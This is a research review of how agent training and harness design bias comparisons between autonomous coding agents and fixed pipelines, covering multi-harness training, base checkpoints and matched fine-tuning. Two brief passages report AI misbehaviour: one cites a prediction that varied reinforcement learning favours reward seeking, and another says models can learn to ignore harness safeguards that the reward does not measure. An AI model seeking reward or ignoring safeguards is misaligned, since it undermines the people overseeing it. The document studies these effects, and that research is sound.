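The gap was still 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to none, when the model should have had little private reasoning for the harness to discard. The rest of the memory handling must therefore matter a great deal. In the standard harness, the model also did twice as well with no reasoning as with a low level of it, possibly because it wrote more of its thinking in visible notes, which that harness keeps. If so, a model trained to keep good notes might lose much less there.

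Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows the gap too. Faisal reports that it scored 97.5% with Google's adaptation and 49.8% without it. On the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, but giving only GPT its developer's adaptation would put it ahead.

A harness built by someone other than the model's developer can produce a gain of this size. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way on the public games, compared with 38.3% in OpenAI's own set-up, and a pair of Claude models scored about 99%. The researchers gave the model a second try, with more reasoning effort, at games where it had scored below 80, and kept the better result. The second tries account for some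 of the difference, and being able to run code presumably accounts for much more, but GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did not depend on the conditions OpenAI had trained it in.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the standard set-up compares models through one minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapted score is usually more useful for choosing a product. Neither score shows how much of the gap comes from training. Measuring that would require training one copy of a model with its reasoning kept and another with only its notes, then testing both copies under both conditions.

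### What the results mean for bounded systems

The first section split the effect of agent training into a general gain and a gain specific to the agent, a. The agent-specific gain can itself have two parts. Let ℓ be the part that helps in any agent loop, such as the habit of testing a change and trying again. Let h be the extra part that helps only in the native harness. Then a = ℓ + h, and the two kinds of comparison measure different things:

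native harness − another agent harness = untrained gap + h

native harness − pipeline = untrained gap + ℓ + h − b

As before, b is the training gain specific to the pipeline. ℓ cancels out of the first line because both harnesses are agent loops. Suppose agent training adds 15 points in every agent loop, with no extra gain in the developer's own harness. GPT would do equally well in Codex and in an equally good rival, and a researcher would correctly report no advantage for Codex. The training would still put a pipeline running the same weights at a 15-point disadvantage.

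Codex, Claude Code, Pi and most of the other harnesses in these studies are loops in which the model chooses each action. The studies therefore provide some evidence about h and almost none about ℓ. Codex's results show little sign of a large h for GPT-6 Astra, but h could be several points for Claude Opus 5. These estimates are loose because a native harness poorly suited to the tasks could hide a real benefit from training. To separate the effect of training from the harness's suitability, researchers need to run a developer's harness both with its own model and with others. *When Agents Fail* (2026) has part of the right design, since it runs four models from other developers in Codex and repeats every task four times, but it includes no OpenAI model for comparison.

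Two of the studies include harnesses with more structure than a plain loop. Triframe fixes the order of advice, proposals and ratings before each action, and GPT-5 did at least as well there as in Codex. Starace found that Claude models gained from a multi-agent structure on the harder GAIA questions, while models from other developers did not. A model with agent training can evidently work well inside some fixed structure, but in both cases the model still chooses the actions, so neither result shows how it would do if a program chose them.

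The memory problem on ARC-AGI-3 may be more relevant to pipelines. A pipeline like Agentless starts each step with a fresh prompt, so the model loses its earlier reasoning. A model that always had that reasoning available in training may not write down everything the next step needs. The loss should be far smaller than 30 points, because fixing a bug in a few steps depends much less on memory than learning a game over hundreds of moves. A designer could measure the loss by running the pipeline with and without the model's reasoning carried forward between steps, while the program still chooses every step.

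## Models trained across many harnesses

Some developers now train one model in many harnesses so that its skill doesn't depend on any particular one. This seems to make fixed-model comparisons fairer, because training doesn't favor a single harness. The evidence supports this when both systems are agents. It is much weaker when one is a pipeline, because developers have varied almost everything about their training harnesses except that the model chooses the next action.

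### How developers vary the harness

The Chinese video company Kuaishou trains its coding model this way. Its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), released in July, lists three ways a model can overfit to a single harness:

- **Format.** The model sticks to one way of writing tool calls, and many more of its calls fail when the format changes.
- **Context structure.** The model relies on the order in which the harness lays out the history, and does worse when that order changes.
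- **Control flow.** The model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect and when to stop, and can't plan for itself without those prompts.

The ALFWorld models that wrote malformed calls after a schema change had the first problem.

Kuaishou ran reinforcement learning in mini-swe-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Mini-swe-agent gives a clean training signal because it is simple and never shortens the history, while the others are closer to what customers use. Kuaishou also changed the tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts in its training data, and added faults such as missing software packages and cut-off output. Each task works in all these versions because the tests check the final code, not the transcript.

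Kuaishou does not report a comparison with a copy trained in only one harness, so it isn't clear how much the variety helped. It ran most of its evaluations in Claude Code and argues that differences in score therefore reflect the models' ability, but they could also reflect how much each model was trained in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 69.2% and KAT-Coder-V2.5 came second with 65.2%. Claude Code is the native harness of the first and one of the training harnesses of the second. They may be the best models, but using one harness for every model doesn't rule out the possibility that training in that harness raised their scores.

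Xiaomi built "mini-harnesses" for training instead of using products such as Codex. The mini-harnesses all start from the same minimal agent loop and have interchangeable prompts, tools and context management. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives two reasons for not training in existing products. These products contain many instructions and safeguards that the reward doesn't measure, so the model can learn to ignore them. Their parts also depend on each other, so researchers can't easily change one at a time.

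Xiaomi trained its model in four mini-harnesses and held out Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent for testing. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, the average score in the three held-out harnesses rose from about 50% to 66% during training. The score gap between the training and held-out harnesses also narrowed. But Xiaomi had no copy of the model trained in a single harness for comparison, and such training might have raised the held-out scores too.

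Xiaomi published more detail for a smaller model. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data generated by MiMo and then ran reinforcement learning in four mini-harnesses. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Stage | Average of four training harnesses | Codex | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | Highest minus lowest of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.9% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 60.6% | 24.2 |
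| After fine-tuning | 62.6% | 58.5% | 61.7% | 65.3% | 6.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.7% | 61.1% | 65.3% | 66.7% | 6.8 |

All of the reduction in the spread between harnesses came from the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning across four harnesses then raised every score but left the spread at 6.8 points. It added an average of 4.1 points in the training harnesses and 2.5 in the others, so some of the gain was probably still specific to the mini-harnesses. Xiaomi also trained a copy of this model in a single harness but gives only one score for it on each benchmark, so we can't tell whether it would have done as well in other harnesses.

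A model trained on runs from many harnesses can still be tuned most heavily to one. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding models whose developer fine-tuned them on 1.3 billion tokens of runs from harnesses such as OpenHands and OpenCode, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in the harness it ships to customers. Lee and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on several formats can still use them after reinforcement learning in just one. The Laguna models may therefore work well in other harnesses, but their last and largest gains could still be specific to the developer's harness.

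### Choosing 18 harnesses out of 243

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison that Kuaishou and Xiaomi left out. They divided a harness into five components and had Claude Opus 4.7 write two alternatives to the original version of each:

| Component | Original | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules inside a simulated product | The same rules inside a story with roles |
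| Tools | Plain names | Related names, plus decoy tools | Meaningless names, plus decoy tools |
| Observations | Raw output | Server details added | XML-style labels added |
| Context | Full history | Older turns summarised, last five kept | Last three turns kept, summary moved to a file |
| Workflow | No fixed procedure | Plan before acting | Plan, then check progress every three steps |

Five components with three versions each give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained in 18 of them, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different components appears equally often.

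A smaller case shows how this balance works. Suppose there are three components with two variants each, which makes eight possible harnesses. These four are balanced:

| Prompt | Tool names | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Plain | Free |
| Direct | Meaningless | Plan first |
| Story | Plain | Plan first |
| Story | Meaningless | Free |

In any two columns, each of the four possible pairs appears exactly once. If meaningless names had always appeared with the plan-first workflow, the model might have learned to handle such names only when it also had to plan. The balanced set avoids this and leaves four combinations for testing.

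In the full design, any two components have 3 × 3 = 9 possible pairs of variants, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. A theorem about such designs also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses. The smallest number that meets both conditions is 18. Each variant then appears in six harnesses and each pair in two.

Bai and colleagues trained a model on ClawGym, a collection of general tasks that an agent carries out in a folder of files. They paired each task with a randomly chosen harness and the one most similar to it, and trained the model on the task in both. Each GRPO run had 300 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, for a total of 38,400 attempts. They also trained a control copy with the same settings, but only in the original harness.

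### What varied training changed

These are the scores on ClawGym-Bench for Qwen3-30B-A3B trained with GRPO:

| Training | Original harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 34.80 | 37.56 |
| Original harness only | 59.82 | 48.12 | 46.02 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63 | 58.60 | 49.62 |

In a fixed-model comparison, the single-harness copy would score 11.7 points higher in the original harness than its average across the unseen combinations. With the varied copy, the lead would be 1.0 points. Almost all of the apparent advantage came from training, and varied training removed most of it while lowering the score in the original harness by only 0.19 points.

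The copy trained across many harnesses beat the single-harness copy in all 24 comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two training methods, three benchmarks and both kinds of unfamiliar harness. The differences ranged from almost nothing to about 15 points.

The varied copy had practised with every part and every pair of parts in the "unseen" combinations, though, so only the full combinations were new to it. The single-harness copy had seen only the original version of each part, and these originals make up a third of the parts in the test harnesses. Much of the 10.5-point difference may therefore come from practice with the parts rather than a general ability to adapt.

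Claude Code is a stricter test because it wasn't used in training, and the advantage there was 3.6 points. Before training, the model scored 2.8 points higher in Claude Code than in the 18 test combinations, but after varied training it scored 9.0 points lower. Varied training had raised its score by 23.8 points in the test combinations but by only 12.1 in Claude Code. About half the gain was specific to this family of harnesses, so the varied checkpoint biases even a comparison between two agent harnesses.

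The measured benefit of varied training also depends on which single harness serves as the control. Bai and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B in three other single harnesses, and the original was the worst of the four to train in. Averaged over three benchmarks in Claude Code, the copy trained in the original harness scored 28.6 and the copy trained in 18 harnesses scored 37.2. Another copy scored almost as high, at 36.1, after training in a single demanding harness with decoy tools, cluttered output, heavy summarising and regular progress checks. The varied copy still led it by 5 points in the unseen combinations.

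More variety didn't always help. For the 4B model on ClawGym-Bench, training in three harnesses that together included every variant gave about three quarters of the full gain in the unseen combinations. With the same number of attempts, training in all 243 harnesses did worse than training in a balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. A random set of 18 scored 47.9, compared with 52.8 for the balanced set. Bai and colleagues repeated their evaluations but do not report repeating the training, so some of these smaller differences may be due to chance.

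### Using other harnesses only after failure

In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) varied the harness more selectively. They had a language model diagnose failed runs and write 19 altered versions of DeepSeek Harness, each aimed at a particular kind of failure. One version reminds the model to read every page of search results, another tells it to apply all of a task's conditions together, and a third warns it to finish when few steps remain.

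During training, the model first made eight attempts at a task in the original harness. If all eight failed, GRPO had no training signal, so the model made one attempt in each of eight altered harnesses and learned from those. The scores below come from the original harness, without the help added in the altered ones, and are averaged over three attempts per task. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and DBBench tests work with databases.

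| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| Original harness only | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| Original harness, with eight new attempts after failure | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Half original harness, half Claude Code | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| Harness-S | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

The gains carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw on both benchmarks tested there, AppWorld and SWE-Gym. In Claude Code, the Harness-S copy beat the copy that had made half its training attempts there. But it did worse in both outside harnesses than in the original harness.

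The added help also made less difference after training. Before training, picking the most promising harness for each AppWorld task raised the average score by 13.5 points over the original harness. After training, it added only 4.6 points, apparently because the model had learned to do much of what the reminders covered without being prompted. The same fixed steps in a pipeline might likewise help an untrained model a great deal and a trained one much less.

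Simply mixing Claude Code into training lowered scores in the home harness by 1 to 2 points on AppWorld and DBBench, whereas training on varied harnesses barely lowered the home score of Bai and colleagues' model. One possible reason is that their 18 harnesses were variations on a single design, so practice in one also helped in the others. *HarnessBandit* (2026) describes the general problem that an update computed in one harness may either improve the model in other harnesses too or overfit to that one.

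Training in several harnesses doesn't guarantee that a model will do well in a new one. When Le and colleagues trained on old attempts from several harnesses, reinforcement learning added no significant gain in a harness held out from training.

### Every training harness was an agent loop

Of the components Bai and colleagues list, the workflow matters most for a comparison with a pipeline. The original version imposes no procedure. The first variant makes the model write a plan before it acts, and the second adds a progress check every three steps. In all three, the model chooses each tool call and can change course after seeing a result. None uses a program to impose a fixed sequence, such as listing files, writing a patch and then stopping. All 243 harnesses are therefore autonomous configurations, though some have slightly more structure.

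The other developers' harnesses are limited in the same way. Kuaishou's range from a plain ReAct loop to loops with explicit planning and reflection. Xiaomi's all start from one agent loop. The example alterations that Zhang and colleagues published add instructions and reminders.

Varied training can therefore reduce h, the part of the agent's gain that depends on one harness. It doesn't directly reduce ℓ, the part that helps in any agent loop, and may increase it. Suppose a pipeline scored the same with both of Bai and colleagues' trained checkpoints. Switching from the single-harness checkpoint to the varied one would leave the agent's lead over the pipeline about the same in the original harness, but would increase it by 3.6 points in Claude Code and by 10.5 points in one of the unseen combinations. A tester who chose the varied checkpoint and an unfamiliar agent harness to be fair would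 have made the comparison harder for the pipeline.

Training in many harnesses could strengthen ℓ. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this in a toy experiment, even for a trait that earned no reward of its own. If attempts with one more tool call to check the work succeed more often in every agent loop, training in 18 harnesses would reinforce that habit in all of them, while a habit specific to one tool name would be reinforced in only a few. The model could become less tied to any one harness and more used to working in a loop.

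The same reasoning applies to unwanted behaviours. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking.

Varied training could also help a model perform in a pipeline. Bai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate their models' runs on six skills, and the largest improvements were in keeping track of progress, recovering from errors and following the harness's procedure. A model that follows procedures better should be less likely to write a patch when a pipeline step requires only a list of files. Practice with shortened histories might also help with a pipeline's short, fresh prompts. But Kuaishou's fix for control-flow overfitting teaches the model to manage without outside structure, which is of little use in a pipeline. These effects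 could partly cancel out, and none of the four teams reports testing a checkpoint from varied training in a fixed pipeline.

That test would be easy to run, since Xiaomi has released its 9-billion-parameter model, and it would show how far varied training carries over. A more ambitious experiment would add bounded workflows to the training. If Bai and colleagues replaced their plan-first variant with a fixed sequence of steps, six of their 18 harnesses would be bounded and the design would stay balanced. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 was trained on pipeline examples and agent runs together, which suggests that one model can learn from both. Researchers could then test the trained model in an agent harness and a pipeline that were both new to it. Unlike matched adaptation, this would need only one checkpoint, but the model would still get twice as much practice as an agent, because twelve of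 the harnesses would be agent loops.

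## Base checkpoints, and adapting the model to each configuration before testing

Researchers could avoid the bias from agent training by testing a base checkpoint, saved before that training began. They could also try to correct the bias by training the model for each configuration before comparing them. Testing a base checkpoint takes little compute, but the scores are hard to interpret. Training for each configuration takes much more compute and gives a better test, though nobody appears to have published such a test comparing an agent with a pipeline.

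### The case for a base checkpoint

A base checkpoint is saved before post-training, so it should not be adapted to Codex, Claude Code or any other harness. In the notation of the first section, the specific gains a and b should both be close to zero. The test needs no training, and anyone can repeat it if the weights are public.

Base weights contain useful information about how good a model can become. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked models by how well they predicted recent text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific abstracts. They then fine-tuned the models on 24 benchmarks and compared the first ranking with the models' ranking by benchmark score. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. Tau averaged 0.78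 for base models but 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, so post-training had made text prediction a weaker guide to performance after fine-tuning.

However, predicting text involves no harness. To compare an agent with a pipeline, researchers need the model's scores on real tasks. Base checkpoints often do badly on these tasks for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Low scores that mostly reflect format

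Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested a small base model, Gemma-3-1B, on diagnosing hospital cases from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. It scored 21.9%, worse than random guessing. After brief reinforcement learning that used only one labelled case, it scored 42.3%. The model can't have learned much medicine from one case, so its first score was probably low mainly because the task was unfamiliar.

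Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar effect on the general-knowledge exam. Models did no better than chance until their pretraining compute reached about 10²² operations. Models fine-tuned on 64,000 similar questions began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as much. A score near chance from a base checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

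The problem is probably worse for an agent than for a pipeline. Alibaba Cloud reported 43.3% for the base weights of its largest Qwen3.5 model on a test that apparently used a fixed pipeline, which suggests that a strong base model can already fill in a pipeline's steps. An agent also has to write a valid tool call on every turn and recognise when it has finished. If the same weights scored 2% as an agent, the pipeline's 41-point lead would mostly show that base models can't operate tools. A base checkpoint may therefore favour the bounded configuration as strongly as an agent-trained checkpoint favours the autonomous one.

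Putting solved examples in the prompt helps a little. Zhang and colleagues found that the average agreement between the 24 benchmarks' model rankings was 0.52 when models got only the question, 0.61 when they got five solved examples first, and 0.76 after fine-tuning. A few examples of each pipeline step would fit easily into a prompt. But a single agent run can be far longer than typical pretraining sequences, so a base checkpoint might not be able to learn from even one.

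Even a clear result from a model without agent training may not hold after training. In the household simulator, the rich harness led the bare one by 21.6 points before the 7B model had any training in the game. With a trained copy for each harness, the lead was 22.3 points under one training method and 5.9 under the other. The early test was almost exactly right in one case and nearly four times too high in the other, and nothing in its result could have told the researchers which to expect. (That model was instruction-tuned, so a true base checkpoint might have been a worse guide.)

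### Agent data in "base" weights

Some developers now add agent data before post-training begins. The mid-training for *daVinci-Dev* included 3.1 billion tokens of real agent runs, in which a model worked with build systems, test suites and code-checking tools. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes AgentFounder-30B, a web-research agent. Its developers continued pretraining on synthetic agent data to make what they call a "pre-aligned" foundation model, then fine-tuned it. The finished agent scored 72.8% on GAIA and 39.9% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The weights from just before fine-tuning would be a base checkpoint by the usual definition, but the developers had already prepared the model for autonomous work.

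Developers can bias a base model towards agents without training it on agent transcripts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models and found that the newer ones had a large lead, which disappeared after equal fine-tuning. Some developers had mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining data. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 had tried different data mixtures and used benchmark scores to help choose between them. A developer who selected pretraining data by its effect on agent benchmarks could favour agents in the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to compare base models at face value.

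Researchers need a base checkpoint's training data to know what it learned from. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models released with every training stage, checkpoint and datapoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) lists some of the checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first stage of pretraining ends after 5.93 trillion tokens, and a second stage adds 100 billion more. Researchers could take the weights from the end of the first stage, before mid-training, and search the data for any agent runs it contains.

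They could also track the gap between an agent and a pipeline through the later stages of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public Olmo 3 checkpoints saved after supervised fine-tuning, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and at the end of post-training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used a similar series for a different purpose, testing 16 checkpoints of the 7B reasoning model, 13 of them saved partway through reinforcement learning, on the same 76 tasks with the same scoring. Running each checkpoint both as an agent and in a pipeline would show at which stage one configuration began to outperform the other.

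A 7B model may be too weak for a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, so the tasks would have to be easier. Many stronger models can't be tested this way because their developers haven't released the base weights. *Olmo 3* gives Qwen 3 32B as an example. Where base weights are available, they are more useful as a starting point for training than for direct testing.

### Equal fine-tuning before a test

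The closest precedent for matched adaptation comes from comparisons between different models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean training that prepares a model for a type of question without showing it the actual test questions. They consider this legitimate and probably impossible to prevent, so they propose giving every model the same preparation before testing.

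To measure the effect, they divided their models at November 2023 and fitted this formula to the scores:

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute (the 7 and 19 points in the first section).

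To remove that lead, the researchers fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for the knowledge exam, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for the mathematics exam. The 56 models also moved an average of 4.8 places in the ranking on the knowledge exam and 7.7 on the mathematics exam, where one model moved 21 places.

Another of their experiments is closer to a comparison of configurations. ARC and HellaSwag are two sets of questions usually scored by which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no lead in that format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, without changing the models' weights, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones. Fine-tuning every model on other multiple-choice questions removed that lead too, so it came from the newer models' greater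 practice with the format.

Zhang and colleagues applied equal fine-tuning on a larger scale, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of every model for every benchmark, 1,464 copies in all. For each copy, they tried three learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights) and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks typically put 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

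Much of that agreement reflects differences in size, because large models beat small ones at almost everything after fine-tuning. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average agreement rose only from 0.19 to 0.28. Equal preparation removes a large bias, but it may not show which system is better when the two perform similarly, as an agent and a pipeline running on models of the same size could well do.

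The choice of training data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned copies of one base model, each on 1,000 examples from a different mathematics collection, and their scores on the same test varied by more than 16 points. A researcher could easily produce a gap that large between an agent and a pipeline by finding better training examples for one than for the other.

Wang and Heckel's own method uses almost no worked examples. They first train the model by reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. They then give it the benchmark's questions without the answers and reward it for matching the majority of its own attempts. The choice of problem changed the final score by less than a point. For a very small model, the whole test took 6.6 times as much compute as testing the model directly, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on worked examples.

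Before this training, models that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics scored an average of 27 points higher than their shared base model. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, although the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept an advantage. Training the models equally before testing can therefore remove most of a lead that comes from familiarity and still leave a difference that has another cause.

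Wang and Heckel point out that majority voting doesn't suit code, and they have not tried the method on agents. Bug-fixing tasks come with tests that can supply the reward instead. Researchers would still have to read some of the model's output, because this kind of training can go badly wrong. When Wang and Heckel left out the single solved problem on the hospital cases, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

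If buyers trusted scores measured after every model had received the same preparation, developers would also have less reason to train for one particular test. *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmarks as a game between developers. Under current practice, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. When every model gets the same tuning before the test, the game has, under mild conditions, exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

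### From comparing models to comparing configurations

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their proposal to the 1968 Olympics, held in Mexico City at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. A fixed-model comparison also suffers from uneven preparation, but it is more like testing only runners who trained in Mexico City to find out whether people run faster there or at sea level. A fair comparison needs two groups of runners, one trained for each place.

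The two copies can't have identical training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same text, but a pipeline needs examples of file lists and patches, while an agent needs whole runs with tool calls. Researchers can give both copies the same bugs to fix, but the copies may learn different amounts of general programming from them. Testing each copy in both configurations would help show whether they did.

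We also have no reason to expect adaptation to close the gap between an agent and a pipeline. Older and newer models performed equally well after equal fine-tuning, which is good evidence that preparation had caused the difference between them. But an agent and a pipeline might perform differently however long they are trained, because a fixed sequence of steps can exclude something the task requires. A gap that remains after adaptation could be a real effect of autonomy or a sign of too little training, and a single score isn't enough to determine which.

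Zhang and colleagues could check their rankings against a measure from outside the benchmarks: how well each model predicted text. Researchers comparing configurations have no such measure, but they could still use Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' other check, which was to create an artificial lead and then remove it. They could start from two checkpoints of the same model, one from before agent training and one from after. If adaptation has removed the bias, the gap between the agent and the pipeline should be about the same for both checkpoints.

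### A protocol for an agent and a pipeline

A usable version of matched adaptation could go as follows:

1. Choose a model with public checkpoints from before and after agent training. The earlier one should follow instructions well enough to succeed sometimes in both configurations, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from.
2. Collect tasks with automatic tests, and divide them into training, validation and final test sets, with no repository in more than one set.
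3. Make two copies of each checkpoint. Train one as an agent and the other in the pipeline, using the same tasks and training method, but choose the learning rate separately for each on the validation tasks.
4. Save each copy at several points in training, and test every saved copy in both configurations.
5. Repeat the training with different random seeds, and plot the scores against the amount of training.

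The table shows what the results might look like for the agent-trained model in the first section's example, which scored 60 as an agent and 45 in the pipeline. The numbers are invented.

| Training attempts per copy | Agent copy as agent | Agent copy in pipeline | Pipeline copy as agent | Pipeline copy in pipeline | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 45 | 58 | 50 | 11 |
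| 4,000 | 62 | 46 | 56 | 54 | 8 |
| 16,000 | 63 | 46 | 55 | 57 | 6 |

The matched gap is the agent's score on the agent copy minus the pipeline's score on the pipeline copy. It falls from 15 to 6 points and is still falling at the end, so 6 probably overestimates the agent's lasting lead. Stopping at 1,000 attempts would have given a gap of 11 points.

The other columns show how much the answer depends on training. At 16,000 attempts, the agent leads by 17 points on the agent copy and trails by 2 on the pipeline copy. The difference between those two gaps is the interaction:

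interaction = (63 − 46) − (55 − 57) = 19

The interaction here is larger than either gap, so a comparison using only one copy is unreliable. If the interaction were close to zero, both copies would give about the same gap, and a fixed-model comparison would be reliable.

Testing at several amounts of training also protects against being misled by a single odd result, such as the unexpectedly low score of one Kimi-Dev checkpoint after fine-tuning on 200 runs.

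The table contains 14 separate scores, since the two copies are identical at the start. With the run-to-run variation typical of SWE-bench Verified, the interaction would have a standard deviation of about 3 points with one run per score and 1.5 with four. Four runs per score would mean 56 benchmark runs for one starting checkpoint. Researchers could save money by testing the mismatched pairs only at the beginning and end.

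### What counts as the same budget

Suppose the agent uses 60,000 tokens per attempt at a task and the pipeline uses 15,000. If each copy makes 4,000 attempts, the agent copy processes 240 million tokens and the pipeline copy 60 million. To match the agent copy's token total, the pipeline copy would need 16,000 attempts, which would give it four times as much practice at fixing bugs.

Matching the tasks and attempts gives both copies the same exposure to bugs. This approach suits a researcher who wants to know what each configuration can learn from a given set of problems, which matters when good tasks are scarce. Matching compute suits a developer with a fixed budget. Token counts are a poor substitute for compute because much of an agent's history is tool output, which the model reads but usually isn't trained on.

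Researchers can compare the two copies at both equal attempts and equal compute. They can train both for the same number of attempts, then continue training the one that used less compute until its compute matches the other's, which just adds a point to its curve. If the same configuration wins both comparisons, the choice of budget doesn't matter. If the winner changes, the result depends on whether tasks or compute are scarcer, and the researchers should report both figures.

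Engineering effort is the hardest to match. Spending six weeks on the agent's tools and an afternoon on the pipeline's prompts would bias the result even if the training were identical. Matching hours helps only if the engineers are equally good at building both. It may be better to have one automated process improve both harnesses for the same number of rounds.

Giving each copy the same amount of extra training also doesn't equalize the total training each has had for its own configuration. If a developer has already trained a model on a million agent attempts, another 4,000 attempts for each copy still leave the pipeline's copy with far less relevant training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore specify that the fine-tuning must be "sufficient" as well as equal, and warn that this usually takes a significant amount. The short adaptation in the household simulator, for example, closed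 only part of the gap.

How quickly a model adapts probably depends on what it lacks. It can learn a new call format from only a few hundred examples, but a skill that earlier training neglected or weakened may take much more training. The training method can also limit how well the model adapts. Many researchers save money by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used adapters and suggest that incomplete adaptation may explain some of the remaining disagreement between their rankings.

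### HarnessForge: adjusting the harness and the model together

The protocol so far changes the weights but not the harnesses. In practice, developers also adapt the harness to the model, so a team might want to compare the best agent and the best pipeline it can build by adjusting both the weights and the harness. In *HarnessForge*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) automated that process for agents.

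The method divides a harness into planning, action and memory. Planning covers how the system breaks up a task and when it stops, action covers the tools and their rules, and memory covers what the system stores and later shows to the model. The process has three rounds. In each round, GPT-5.5 reads failed runs, works out which part of the harness was at fault and writes eight revised versions. The method tests these on 200 tasks and keeps four, then tests the four on another 200 tasks and keeps two. Finally, it trains an adapter for each surviving harness on that harness's successful runs, so each harness has its own copy of the model.

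Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B and used 3,800 training tasks, separate from the tests. They also tried improving only the harness or only the model. ToolHop questions need several tool calls in a row, and SearchQA questions need evidence from several documents.

| What changed over three rounds | ToolHop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.0 | 34.3 |
| Model only | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Harness only | 50.3 | 39.0 |
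| Both | 52.8 | 42.0 |

Changing both the harness and the model worked best, and the harness contributed more than the training. The table gives only weak support for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the gains come from the harness and the model evolving together. On ToolHop, the separate gains were 9.2 points for the harness and 5.6 for the model, but changing both added only 11.8 points rather than the full 14.8, so the gains partly overlapped. On SearchQA, changing both added 7.7 points, close to the 7.4 expected from adding the separate gains.

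Chen and colleagues got better evidence of fit by running harnesses and models from different rounds in every combination on API-Bank, a benchmark of 114 requests that require the right calls to outside services. The original pair scored 69.3% and the final pair 77.2%. The final harness averaged 71.9% with earlier models, and the final model averaged 71.1% with earlier harnesses. The new harness alone therefore added about 2.6 points and the new model alone about 1.8, while the two together added 7.9.

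The remaining difference of about 3.5 points is only a rough estimate of the interaction, because the mismatched scores are averages over several rounds. It amounts to four requests out of 114, so chance could explain it. Chen and colleagues' result is in the direction that a fit between harness and model would predict, but the effect is much smaller than the 22 points that NVIDIA found for Codex.

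*HarnessForge* also shows how hard it is to define an equal budget. Chen and colleagues trained the competing systems on the same 3,800 tasks and counted the attempts each one used. They did not count GPT-5.5's work on the harnesses, which is the automated equivalent of engineering effort. Replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning raised the number of attempts from 12,000 to 45,600. Depending on the method, it added 0.5 to 1.5 points on ToolHop and 1 to 2 points to the share of API-Bank requests completed.

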